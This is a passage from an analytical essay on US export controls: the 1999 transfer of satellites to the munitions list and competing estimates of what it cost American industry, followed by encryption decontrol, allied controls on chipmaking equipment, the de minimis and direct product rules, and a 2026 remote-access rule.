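Even so, a stricter rule for satellites was an odd answer to this leak. The engineers had given advice about rockets, and that advice already required a State licence, so the government could and did act against the companies under the old rules. Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement in 2002, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed with Hughes to a $32 million settlement in 2003. The Senate committee blamed poor funding and training of the Defense monitors, which Congress could have fixed without moving any satellite to another list. The best argument for the move is that it put one department in charge and ended the dispute about monitors. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* that Commerce's licences for three of the satellites had not required a monitor, which could have helped the companies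 in court.

The act put all satellites and their components on the munitions list from 15 March 1999 and took away the President's power to remove them. They became the only dual-use items the law required the government to control as weapons. The change applied to sales everywhere, although the problem that prompted it concerned China. The Bureau of Export Administration's (later BIS, part of Commerce) *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) acknowledged that other countries made commercial satellites and that US allies controlled them as dual-use items. Some American companies were already complaining about slower licensing, and allied governments said it created a bias against US suppliers.

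### How the rules lost orders

Suppose that after March 1999 an American company bids to build a satellite for a Middle Eastern operator, to be insured in London and launched by a European company. The bidder needs State Department approval before it can discuss the satellite's technical performance with the customer, because ITAR controls exports of technical information as well as hardware. The insurers need technical details to judge the risk, and the launch company needs them to fit the satellite to its rocket. The ground controllers may also need help from the satellite's maker. An agreement covers only the foreign parties it names, so the company may have to negotiate several and wait for State to approve each one. Hoffner explains that under Commerce's rules, a company that had its initial export licence generally needed no further licences to exchange information about the satellite.

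A European competitor could hold the same conversations without waiting for Washington, provided that it disclosed no controlled American technology. This was a serious advantage because a late satellite delays the operator's revenue. American industry could lose orders without Washington refusing a licence. In 2003 Arabsat, a satellite operator owned by Arab states, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of from Lockheed Martin, its traditional supplier. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* attributes the decision mainly to fear that US export rules would delay delivery. Telesat, a Canadian operator, tired of the paperwork and ordered its Anik F1R satellite from Astrium.

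Uncertainty made the delay worse. State generally wanted a signed contract or purchase order with an application to export hardware, so the customer had to commit before it knew whether it would get the satellite. Commerce had no such requirement. Because satellites are expensive, the government also had to notify Congress of a sale, and Congress then had 30 days to object. Officials often held back the notification until they had settled every question about the licence, which could take months. A customer that needed a satellite by a fixed date could reasonably prefer a supplier in a country with a simpler licensing process.

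American companies also passed up some orders themselves. Preparing a bid costs money, and a company that expected trouble over export licences might not make a serious effort. The Space Review gives the example of Koreasat 5, a South Korean satellite with both civil and military uses. Industry executives estimated that American makers had avoided three to six contracts outside China for such reasons since 1999.

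The 1999 act also made the satellite industry pay for monitoring. The government had to monitor all activities connected with a foreign launch, unless the launch took place in a NATO country or another major allied country. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) describes how poorly this requirement matched the risk. At Russian launch sites, the law required a US monitor and company guards for the table that had held the satellite, even after the satellite had moved to the rocket. But it did not require anyone to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

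Most of these reviews ended in approval. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and 4% with conditions, and the remaining 0.3% were refused or returned for lack of information. These figures are from late in the period and cover parts rather than complete satellites, but they show how a control can burden companies while almost never stopping a sale. The reviews may also have deterred some companies from risky deals they expected the government to refuse.

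For business with China, however, the rules often amounted to a refusal. The Tiananmen sanctions already required a presidential waiver for every Chinese launch of an American satellite, and they banned munitions exports to China. After March 1999 that ban covered satellites and their parts. President Clinton signed the last waiver in 1998, for Loral's Chinasat-8, but the government still blocked the satellite's export. From September 2001, further sanctions over missile proliferation stopped all satellite exports to China. By early 2006 Chinese operators had placed more than six orders with European and Israeli makers, and none for satellites subject to US export rules.

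Outside China, the reasons for a lost order are harder to establish. The Space Review relied partly on conversations with satellite executives, who had an interest in blaming the rules. It also warned that governments own many operators and often buy satellites for diplomatic reasons. Other considerations could evidently outweigh the rules. In 2000 Intelsat chose Astrium for its Intelsat-10 satellite, reportedly because of ITAR, but in 2004, with ITAR still in force, it ordered a satellite from Loral as part of a deal to buy Loral's North American fleet.

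### Satellites without American parts

The ITAR rule on re-exports also applied to European satellites that contained even one part from the US munitions list. According to the Departments of Defense and State, no other country controlled the re-export of foreign satellites in this way. The simplest way to avoid the rule was to design satellites without those parts.

Alcatel, a French company, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. Its satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, which continued to sell the product as a version of its Spacebus 4000. Its selling point was that customers could launch it on cheap Chinese rockets and Chinese operators could buy it without US permission. China first launched an Alcatel ITAR-free satellite on 12 April 2005.

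SpaceNews (2008) reported that Thales told customers to expect an ITAR-free satellite to cost no more than about 5% extra. European governments also supported the idea, and nine of them were contributing €190 million to Small GEO, a new design that would be available in an ITAR-free version for slightly more money. The first Small GEO satellite would still contain American parts, because replacing them immediately would have added cost and delay to an already difficult project. European suppliers also needed enough orders to keep a production line running, and their government market was much smaller than that of American companies. For decades before ITAR became a problem, the European Space Agency had wanted every critical component to be made in Europe. The 1999 rules made that policy more urgent, but Europe might have developed some of the parts anyway.

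Then the State Department investigated the Spacebus 4000. Thales had long complained that State was adding ordinary components to the munitions list to stop the company from selling satellites to China, but it abandoned that position in a statement published by SpaceNews. It said that some of its US suppliers had been misclassifying defence articles as commercial or dual-use parts since around 2000. State blamed the American suppliers for any violations and found Thales's procedures satisfactory. Hoffner concludes that the most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite had been subject to ITAR all along, and notes that the government later fined suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York. By 2013 Thales had dropped the product line.

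So European manufacturers had replaced fewer American parts than their customers believed, and the 5% premium probably understated the cost of replacing them all. Some American component makers had kept business that they should have lost under the rules. The discovery matters less for the makers of complete satellites, because a customer that chose Alcatel to avoid American licences had still taken its order away from an American company, whatever parts the satellite contained.

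### The return to Commerce

In its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2010, Congress asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the munitions list. Their 2012 report recommended removing communications satellites without classified components, less capable remote sensing satellites, and most of the parts for both. The departments found that comparable items were available from other countries, so controls stricter than those countries applied brought no security benefit. They also said that when foreign makers stopped buying American parts, the US government lost some of its ability to see what satellites other countries were building, a harm that the usual argument about lost sales leaves out.

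The report supported a reform that the Obama administration already favoured, so it was not a neutral review. Its conclusion still deserves some weight, because both departments had resisted Commerce's claims during the 1990s and were now recommending that Commerce take over. They wanted to keep military and intelligence satellites on the munitions list, as well as assistance with foreign launches and launch failures. The advice that had caused the trouble in 1995 and 1996 would therefore still need a State licence, even if the satellite did not.

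Congress gave the President back his authority over satellites in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013, which President Obama signed in January 2013. The act also banned exports of the transferred satellites and related items to China, North Korea or any state sponsor of terrorism. The State and Commerce Departments published their final rules on 13 May 2014, and most of the changes took effect on 10 November.

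*Export Control Reform* (2014), a Commerce Department presentation on the Federal Aviation Administration's website, describes the new division. Commerce took over commercial communications satellites, less capable remote sensing satellites, planetary probes and thousands of types of parts. State kept sixteen technologies that it considered critical to military functions, including certain antennas, thrusters and atomic clocks. Under certain conditions, a commercial satellite can contain some of these parts and remain under Commerce's rules, according to SpaceRef's *U.S. Department of State Publishes Changes to Regulations That Control Exports*. Otherwise, a single sensitive part would have brought the whole satellite back under ITAR.

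Satellites still needed a licence for every country except Canada, but exporters could now use an exception for many sales to 36 allies and partners. Foreign satellites with American parts now came under Commerce's usual 25% threshold for re-exports, but the threshold was zero for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Departments of Defense and State had proposed this distinction in 2012, using the example of a European satellite with one specially designed American connector. Its maker could sell it to most countries without a US licence, but would need one to send it to China and should expect a refusal.

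The ban on China does not fit easily with the rest of the departments' reasoning, because they admitted that the United States could not keep space technology away from countries of concern when many other countries sold it. But they wanted to deny satellites for Chinese launches until China kept its promises about missile proliferation, and a control meant to apply political pressure can still work when other countries sell the same technology. They also had evidence that China was actively trying to acquire American space technology, and sales could give Chinese engineers the same kind of contact with American experts that the failure reviews had given them.

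The reform therefore removed much of the reason to avoid American parts in satellites, except for anyone who wanted to do business with China. According to Hoffner, China had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites.

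## How much the satellite rule cost US industry

Estimates of the business American companies lost under the 1999 satellite rule range from about $250 million to more than $2 billion a year. The low figures come from surveys in which companies reported their lost sales. The high figures are close to what the loss would be if the rule had caused the entire fall in the American share of the world satellite market.

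### How far the American share fell

According to an industry association, US companies won 75% of orders for commercial geostationary satellites in 1995–99, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. (Geostationary satellites, which include most large communications satellites, circle the equator once a day and so stay above one spot on the ground.) Critics of the rule often repeat another pair of figures, 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. These appear to come from The Space Review's article on the effects of export control, which gives them as average American shares of commercial satellite manufacturing.

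The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) used revenue instead. Using Satellite Industry Association data, it put the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue at 63% in 1996–98, 52% in 1999–2001 and 42% in 2002–06. Its summary also gives 41% for 2002–05, the figure later writers usually quote. It also counted satellites launched, using Federal Aviation Administration records. Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008), in *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, compiled a separate database for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Defense Department.

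| Source | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association | Orders for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellites | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
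| Air Force Research Laboratory | The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
| Van Atta and colleagues | Geostationary satellites, by main contractor | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (2000–06) |

The drop in the American share ranges from 10 to 37 percentage points, and much of that range comes from differences in what the sources count. In the late 1990s, American companies built large fleets of small satellites for low orbits, such as Iridium and Globalstar. In a launch count, each of these counts as much as a large geostationary satellite, so the American share was bound to fall once the fleets were complete. Excluding these fleets reduces the drop from 19 points to 10. Van Atta and colleagues also found a 10-point drop among geostationary satellites, using different records and slightly different years.

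The 38% is the least reliable number in the table because it covers only seven months. Customers order few large satellites, so one or two contracts can change the share a lot. Van Atta and colleagues give the American share of revenue as 37% in 2005 and 75% in 2006. Those are almost exactly the industry association's two figures in reverse order, but they are only one year apart and the same rule applied in both years.

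### From market share to dollars

The usual way to turn a lost share into a lost sum is:

loss = (counterfactual share − actual share) × market size

The counterfactual share is the market share American companies would have held without the rule. Nobody can observe it, so most people use the share from before 1999. The revenue data in the Air Force Research Laboratory study put the world market at $11.0 billion in 2002, $9.8 billion in 2003, $10.2 billion in 2004, $7.8 billion in 2005 and $12.0 billion in 2006, for a total of $50.8 billion. With a counterfactual share of 63% and an actual share of 42%, the loss is 21% of that total, which is $10.7 billion over five years, or about $2.1 billion a year.

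The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, estimated the loss at $21 billion for 1999–2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. An annual loss that large is plausible only if the rule caused nearly all of the decline.

Any estimate of the loss depends on a guess about the market share American companies would have held without the rule. In a market of about $10 billion a year, each percentage point of assumed share is worth about $100 million. If their share would have fallen to 55% anyway, the loss is $1.3 billion a year, and if it would have fallen to 42%, the rule cost them nothing.

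### Hoffner's objections

Hoffner argued in 2020 that studies of this kind had exaggerated the rule's effect. His most striking evidence comes from years those studies left out. The US share was already returning to its earlier level by 2009, and it reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. If the share would have been 63% without the rule, the formula implies that the rule increased American companies' business in 2013, which is absurd. Something other than the rule must have affected the share.

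Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher still without ITAR. The revenue data also include satellites for governments. Foreign companies have little chance of building an American military satellite, so a run of expensive Pentagon launches could raise the US share without any foreign sale. This weakens the 69% as evidence, but it weakens the 63% and the 42% just as much, so it is no reason to prefer the older comparison. Because the share can double from one year to the next, the gradual recovery up to 2009 is better evidence for Hoffner than the peak in 2013.

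He also points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Many satellites launched in 1996–98 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, before Commerce took over, so the 63% figure for those years is a poor measure of how American companies performed under Commerce's rules.

The delay matters even more for the years just after the change. The share fell from 63% to 52% in 1999–2001, when most of the satellites launched had been ordered before March 1999. The rule could still delay deliveries, but US manufacturers cannot have lost many of those orders because of it. The Air Force Research Laboratory treated these three years as a transition for this reason, yet its main comparison is still between 63% and 41%. Only the later fall, from 52% to 42%, came late enough for the rule to explain much of it. If the share would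 have stayed at 52% without the rule, the loss is $5.1 billion over 2002–06, or $1.0 billion a year, about half the earlier figure.

The lag between order and launch also makes the later recovery in the US share harder for the rule's critics to explain. American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the State Department took an average of 52 days in 2003, and 106 days in 2006, to approve the agreements they needed for technical discussions with foreigners. Satellites ordered during those years would mostly have been launched between 2006 and 2010. The US share rose in that period, when it should have kept falling if slow approvals had been driving away many customers.

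Hoffner also argues that the telecommunications crash coincided with the rule. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its plans for a large fleet. A slump shrinks a market, but it changes one country's share only if that country's customers suffer more than others. World satellite manufacturing revenue hardly moved, averaging $10.4 billion a year in 1996–98, $10.5 billion in 1999–2001 and $10.2 billion in 2002–06. The crash did hit American makers harder, because they had supplied most of the low-orbit fleets. That explains the larger fall in the launch counts well, but it explains much less of the 10-point fall among geostationary satellites.

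American companies had also dominated the market while satellites were under ITAR. Hoffner counts only three years between 1976 and 1999 when commercial satellites were free of ITAR. His count overlooks the partial transfer of 1992, but he is right that ITAR did not prevent American dominance. ITAR could still have done harm after 1999, because foreign competition had grown. A slow licence loses an exporter few sales when customers have no other supplier, and in the 1980s few other companies sold comparable satellites. By 1999 European companies did. The 1999 act's monitoring requirements also made the new system stricter than the old one in some respects.

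Finally, Hoffner argues that European industry would have grown anyway, because governments wanted their own space industries for security and jobs. Van Atta and colleagues support him on the timing, reporting that two European companies, EADS and Alcatel, entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before the rule. European governments also invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, which introduced three new basic satellite models in the five years before 2007, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. The American share of the international commercial launch market also fell, from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–06. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed this mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit launches. If anything, the 1999 act should have helped American launch companies, because it made foreign launches of American satellites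 more difficult.

But Europe's growth was partly due to the rule. Europe's share of commercial communications satellites launched was 9% in 1994–98, 11% in 1999–2001 and 23% in 2002–06. Most of that increase came in the last period, when one would expect the rule to have an effect. American companies also said in the 2007 study that the European Space Agency had paid for new products to avoid ITAR. Europe would probably have gained on the United States without the rule, though perhaps more slowly.

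Together, Hoffner's objections rule out $2.1 billion a year as an estimate of the rule's effect. They do not show that the rule had no effect, and he accepts that ITAR and the cost of licensing held the commercial market back.

### What companies said they had lost

The alternative to estimating the cost from market share is to ask the companies. For the 2007 study, BIS sent a questionnaire to 274 companies and business units on 2 February 2007 and collected replies until 24 April. It received and checked 202, a response rate of 74%. The law required companies to answer, and the penalty for refusing was a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Companies could give estimates where their records lacked the information.

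BIS asked for the value of sales lost because of the licensing process in each year from 2003 to 2006. For ITAR, the answers added up to $712 million, $502 million, $628 million and $511 million, a total of $2.35 billion, or $588 million a year. The lost sales were only about 1% of the industry's revenue, but most of that revenue came from domestic customers. Hoffner calculates that they equalled 17% of foreign sales, which is a better guide to what exporters experienced.

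Companies reported losing less than $1 million over the four years under Commerce's rules, although Commerce regulated 21% of the exports they listed for their main foreign markets, compared with 63% for State. The small losses under Commerce suggest that the companies' trouble was with ITAR in particular, not with licensing in general. The difference may partly reflect the fact that the items Commerce regulated were usually less sensitive.

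Several features of the survey could have made the total too high. Companies knew from the questionnaire that BIS was studying the effect of export controls, and exporters who wanted looser rules had a reason to give high estimates. Two trade associations, including the Aerospace Industries Association, helped review the questionnaire and the list of recipients. Two American companies that bid for the same satellite could each report the whole order as lost, and their parts suppliers could report their shares of the order again.

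Other features lower the total. It excludes "lost market opportunities" (the study's term), which presumably means business that companies never bid for. This could be a large omission, since 16% of companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future, and at least a quarter had considered selling only to domestic customers. The total also excludes the losses of companies that did not reply.

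The later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), was much bigger. Officials sent out a mandatory questionnaire in June 2012 and by April 2013 had received 3,780 completed responses from companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government agencies. Of the respondents, 995 had used the export control system for space products or services in 2009–12, and 35% of those 995 said they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of export controls.

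BIS asked these organisations to choose a range for their losses over the four years instead of giving a figure. It then added up the low ends of the ranges to get $988 million and the high ends to get about $2 billion, or between $247 million and $500 million a year. The total covers Commerce's controls as well as ITAR, so the loss from ITAR alone would be lower.

At least $520 million of the $988 million estimate comes from 34 organisations that each put their losses above $10 million, including two that put them above $100 million. Another 226 reported losses below $2 million. If a few large companies had misjudged their losses, the estimate would change considerably, however many small companies BIS surveyed.

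The survey also missed some of the harm. Another 118 organisations reported an adverse effect of export controls but did not use the system at the time, and the Bureau of Industry and Security suggests that bad experiences may have driven some of them out of exporting. In all, 336 organisations said they had avoided exporting items under ITAR, and 257 said the controls had encouraged foreign companies to design out American products or avoid buying them. An American supplier may never learn that a European engineer considered its part and chose another, so it cannot report the lost sale. Some respondents also did not understand the rules well, and 27 of them mentioned ITAR when explaining why they avoided Commerce's controls.

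The lower annual figure in the second survey might mean that the rule was costing less by 2009–12, which would fit the recovery in market share. But the two surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so the decline is weak evidence on its own.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 survey | 2009–12 | $988 million to $2 billion | $247–500 million |
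| 2007 survey | 2003–06 | $2.35 billion | $588 million |
| Formula, 52% counterfactual share | 2002–06 | $5.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Formula, 63% counterfactual share | 2002–06 | $10.7 billion | $2.1 billion |

The highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest. Differences in coverage do not explain the gap. The surveys included services, ground equipment and parts, while the formula covers only satellite manufacturing, so coverage alone should have made the surveys' totals larger.

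The estimates differ mainly because the surveys and the formula attribute lost sales to the rule in different ways. Companies in the surveys report only the lost sales that they know about and blame on licensing, so the surveys probably miss some of the rule's effect. The formula counts every sale that American companies would have made with their old market share, including those lost to cheaper or better European satellites, so it includes much that has nothing to do with the rule. The most defensible estimate seems to be a loss of between $300 million and $1 billion a year in the mid-2000s. The lower half of that range is better supported because companies could identify the sales they lost.

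A lost sale also costs a company less than the sale price, since the company does not have to build the satellite. The companies in the 2007 survey had an average gross margin of about 25%, so a quarter of their revenue was left after the direct cost of what they sold. At that margin, $588 million of lost sales means about $150 million of lost gross profit a year, and $2.1 billion would mean about $530 million. Gross profit pays for research and overheads, so it is a closer measure than sales of how much the rule reduced the companies' ability to compete.

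Companies also spent an average of $49 million a year complying with export controls, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The rule was responsible for only part of this, because Commerce's system has compliance costs too. Compliance cost the main contractors about 1% of their foreign sales, but it cost the small companies that supplied simpler parts and materials between 6% and 8%. Small suppliers could therefore be in real difficulty even if the rule did little damage to the companies that built whole satellites.

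### The Institute for Defense Analyses study

The Defense Department's industrial policy office asked the Institute for Defense Analyses to check the industry's claims. Van Atta and colleagues interviewed all the American companies that assembled satellites and many of their suppliers, and built a database of satellites launched from 1995 to 2006. They found "little quantitative evidence" that export controls had made the main American contractors less successful abroad. They thought the fall in the American share was consistent with wider market trends.

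The study's best evidence concerns individual customers. Many satellite operators buy from their own region whatever the export rules are. Eutelsat, for example, had always bought from European companies, and many American operators bought only American satellites. The study found just one major customer, Telesat of Canada, that had left American suppliers for good after 1999. Telesat had bought fifteen American satellites before the change. It then bought three from Astrium and told the American company that export controls were the reason.

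The study also disputes the best-known example of a lost customer. According to Van Atta and colleagues, Arabsat blamed ITAR for its decision but had never bought an American satellite. That contradicts The Space Review, which described Lockheed Martin as Arabsat's traditional supplier. If the study is right, American industry failed to win a new customer with the 2003 order rather than losing an existing one.

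Counting only customers that left permanently can miss lost sales, though. An operator that gave every third order to a European company to avoid delays would still count as a loyal customer, even though American industry had lost a third of that operator's business. The interviews did identify specific contracts lost to European companies. In one case, an American company lost a bid because it could not give the customer as much technical data as its European rival did. According to the study, even one such loss can be expensive because operators rarely change suppliers in the middle of a series of satellites.

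The study also treats 1995–99 as the period of Commerce control, although Commerce did not take over all commercial satellites until November 1996. Its second period starts in 2000, but elsewhere the study estimates that the first satellites built under the rule were launched in 2002. Satellites ordered before the rule therefore appear in both periods, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

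Van Atta and colleagues did not dismiss the industry's complaints. Licensing delays had become much worse shortly before they wrote, too recently to affect launches, and they thought the damage could be irreversible by the time it showed up there. They also doubted that the rule helped national security, since comparable satellites were available from several countries. On that view, there was a case for changing the rule even if it had cost the industry little.

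### Data that would separate the rule from other causes

A better study would sort orders by contract date, so that a satellite ordered in February 1999 would count as before the rule and one ordered in April as after it, regardless of when they were launched. It would leave out government satellites and operators that buy only from their own region, because the rule could not change who won those orders. For each remaining contract, the researcher would need the price, the customer's country and the bidders' names. The study would also separate China, where US law blocked sales outright, from countries where the problem was delay.

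Even these data might not give a clear answer, because there are so few orders. Suppose customers place 20 open orders a year and American companies have a 60% chance of winning each one. Their share over *n* orders would typically vary by √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*) through chance, which is about 11 percentage points for a single year and 5 points for five years together. The difference between two five-year periods would typically vary by about 7 points. If the rule really had cost American companies 10 points, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. The Institute for Defense Analyses did not find clear quantitative evidence of an effect, but this is therefore only weak evidence that the effect was small.

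Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014, which allows a second test. If American companies had been losing orders because of ITAR, their share of open contracts outside China should have risen after that date. Other conditions also changed in 2014, but they were different from those that changed in 1999, so a fall in share after 1999 and a rise after 2014 would be much harder to explain as coincidence than either alone.

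Records of individual lost sales would help most, and the government already has some. In the 2007 survey, BIS asked companies to list the licences they had been refused, with the customer, the value, whether a competitor had a comparable product and, if known, who won the order. It also asked about sales lost despite getting a licence and follow-on orders lost after a first sale. The law protects each company's answers but allows BIS to publish totals. A table of lost orders by year and winning country would show how many went to foreign competitors with an equivalent satellite and how many customers bought nothing.

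## What a government can do when rivals already sell the item

A government whose rivals sell a comparable item can lift its control, persuade the other suppliers to adopt one, apply its own law to foreign goods made with its parts or technology, or keep the control and accept the cost. Governments often combine these responses. Since 2022 the United States has tried all of them on advanced chips or the machines that make them.

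### Lifting the control

Decontrol lets domestic firms compete again for the sales they were losing and gives customers one less reason to look for another supplier. The United States eased its controls on most commercial satellites in 2014. It also eased controls on encryption software, after first trying to keep foreign availability out of the discussion.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its strength depends largely on the key's length, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. For much of the 1990s, the American government let companies export 40-bit software fairly easily but strictly limited exports of anything much stronger, because it wanted to keep reading the messages of hostile states and criminals. Netscape and Microsoft therefore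 supplied weakened versions of their web browsers abroad.

In November 1996 President Clinton prepared to move commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List, where exporters could normally have filed a foreign availability claim. His executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), ruled out such claims for encryption. Clinton determined that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the government could not discuss the foreign products in public without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign supply but never had to act on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules still contain this exclusion.

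The order kept the evidence secret, but there is a plausible argument for the control. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Even if a careful spy installed a strong foreign product, controlling American browsers and email programs would leave most ordinary traffic readable. Equivalent foreign products would not defeat the control, because few of the people the government wanted to watch would bother to get them. But this argument depends on American software staying dominant abroad, and the control gave foreign customers a reason to stop using that software.

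In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tried to count the encryption products made outside the United States. They posted a call for information to internet discussion groups, read trade magazines and searched the web. By May 1999 they had identified 805 products made in 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, defined here by a list of methods with keys longer than the old 56-bit standard. The researchers had also bought or downloaded some foreign products over the years, and they judged the average quality comparable to that of American ones.

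Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of this work. A bigger weakness is that the survey tallied products rather than sales, so a program with ten users counted the same as one with a million. Some of the increase since 1997 may also reflect better searching. But 167 strong products are far more than a buyer needs, and one good software supplier, unlike a maker of grinding machines, can produce unlimited copies. The quantity criterion is therefore close to meaningless for encryption once a single good product exists.

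The better evidence of harm concerns individual companies. Hoffman and colleagues quote what a presidential advisory panel reported in 1998 about Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. Brokat got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could obtain in American browsers, and it soon had half of the European market. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, so the US control had helped a foreign company enter a much larger business than the one it restricted. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that routed web traffic around the weak encryption in export browsers. There would have been little demand for that product without the American rules.

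Customers could not easily check how strong a product's encryption was, and some foreign sellers took advantage of this by advertising that American products meant red tape and weak encryption. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that foreign products labelled as strong could take business from American ones even if they were less secure than claimed. An assessment of whether foreign products were comparable in quality would miss those losses, because a careful examiner would correctly find the foreign product inferior.

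A bill in the U.S. Senate would have permitted the export of strong encryption as soon as foreign products offered the same strength. In September 1999 the administration announced its own looser controls, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put them into effect on 14 January. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost everywhere, usually after a technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. Seven states that the U.S. government accused of supporting terrorism were still excluded. The bureau promised that American exporters would not be disadvantaged if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. In October 2000 another rule, also called *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed a 30-day wait and the special treatment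 of government customers for the EU and eight other countries.

Lifting a control can be a mistake if the foreign product is not equal to the domestic one for the use the government fears. With software the mistake is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. Decontrol can also come too late to win customers back. Brokat had several years to build its position before American companies could compete on equal terms. A rival that benefits from a control does not always last, though, and Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the dot-com crash.

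### Persuading other suppliers to join

A joint control restricts the foreign supply too. If every supplier applies the same rule, the buyer cannot get the item, and no supplier gains at another's expense. The US government has not always relied on persuasion to get other countries to cooperate. Fergusson and colleagues note that a 1951 act required countries that received American aid to comply with US export controls.

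The most important recent case is chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research were strong in etching and in depositing thin layers of material, but Tokyo Electron of Japan competed with them in both. ASML of the Netherlands led in lithography, which uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but ASML could still sell its next-best type, immersion machines, there. A factory could use these to make quite advanced chips by exposing each layer several times.

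The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July, and the Dutch licence requirement for the better immersion machines followed on 1 September. Neither government named China as the target, and each decides on its own licences. Because so few countries make the equipment, the three governments could act outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked the controls.

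But nearly eleven months passed between the American rule and the Dutch one, and existing licences let ASML ship some of the restricted machines until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Much of that came from old orders for less advanced machines, so the increase was not all stockpiling. Still, Chinese factories had time to buy machines, and a joint control does nothing about machines the buyer already has. In August 2023, before the Dutch rule took effect, Huawei started selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

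The agreement also requires allies to give up sales to counter a danger they may consider less serious. It cannot cover the buyer's own industry. China was making etching machines to the controlled standard by 2015, and its toolmakers gained customers when American, Japanese and Dutch companies had to withdraw. The agreement therefore works best for lithography, where China was furthest behind.

### Applying national law to foreign goods

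A government that cannot persuade a foreign supplier may be able to regulate it anyway. US law does this in two main ways.

Whether the de minimis rule subjects a foreign product to US controls depends on how much of its value comes from controlled American parts. Suppose a German machine sells for $1 million and contains $300,000 of these parts. That 30% share is above the usual 25% threshold, so the maker needs a US licence to sell the machine to a destination for which the parts need one. If the maker replaces $60,000 of the parts with European ones, the share falls to 24% and the requirement no longer applies. American suppliers then lose $60,000 in sales per machine, and the US government loses control over where the machine is sold. Under a zero threshold, replacing only some of the parts would not remove the requirement, but the maker would have a reason to replace all of them, as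 satellite makers did.

The foreign direct product rule can require a US licence for a foreign item because of how it was made, even if it contains no American parts. The rule applies when the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology, and the customer or destination is one the rule covers. In May 2020 the United States applied a version of this rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and in August it extended the rule to many other chips meant for the company. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Huawei's best chips, used American equipment, as did every other advanced chipmaker, so it had to stop supplying them.

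Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 parts with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards over three years. That is Huawei's own count, but it suggests how far a company can go in designing out foreign parts when its survival depends on it. Escaping the direct product rule is much harder than replacing parts, because someone also has to replace the factory's tools. The direct product rule therefore works for longer than the de minimis rule, but the industry that eventually grows in response is also larger and could compete with American toolmakers.

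The threat of these rules can help persuade allies to adopt their own controls, because a supplier country may prefer its own restriction to a foreign one, though it may also resent the pressure. In October 2023 the United States used a zero de minimis threshold to claim authority over two older models of ASML immersion machine that the Dutch had not controlled. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those models under its own licensing, and ASML no longer had to apply to the United States for them. When the United States widened its direct product rules for chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

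In November 2026 the United States went further and announced controls on the use of American chips in third countries by Chinese companies, which had been renting computing power there (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. About 760 Nvidia H200 chips would reach that amount. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers.

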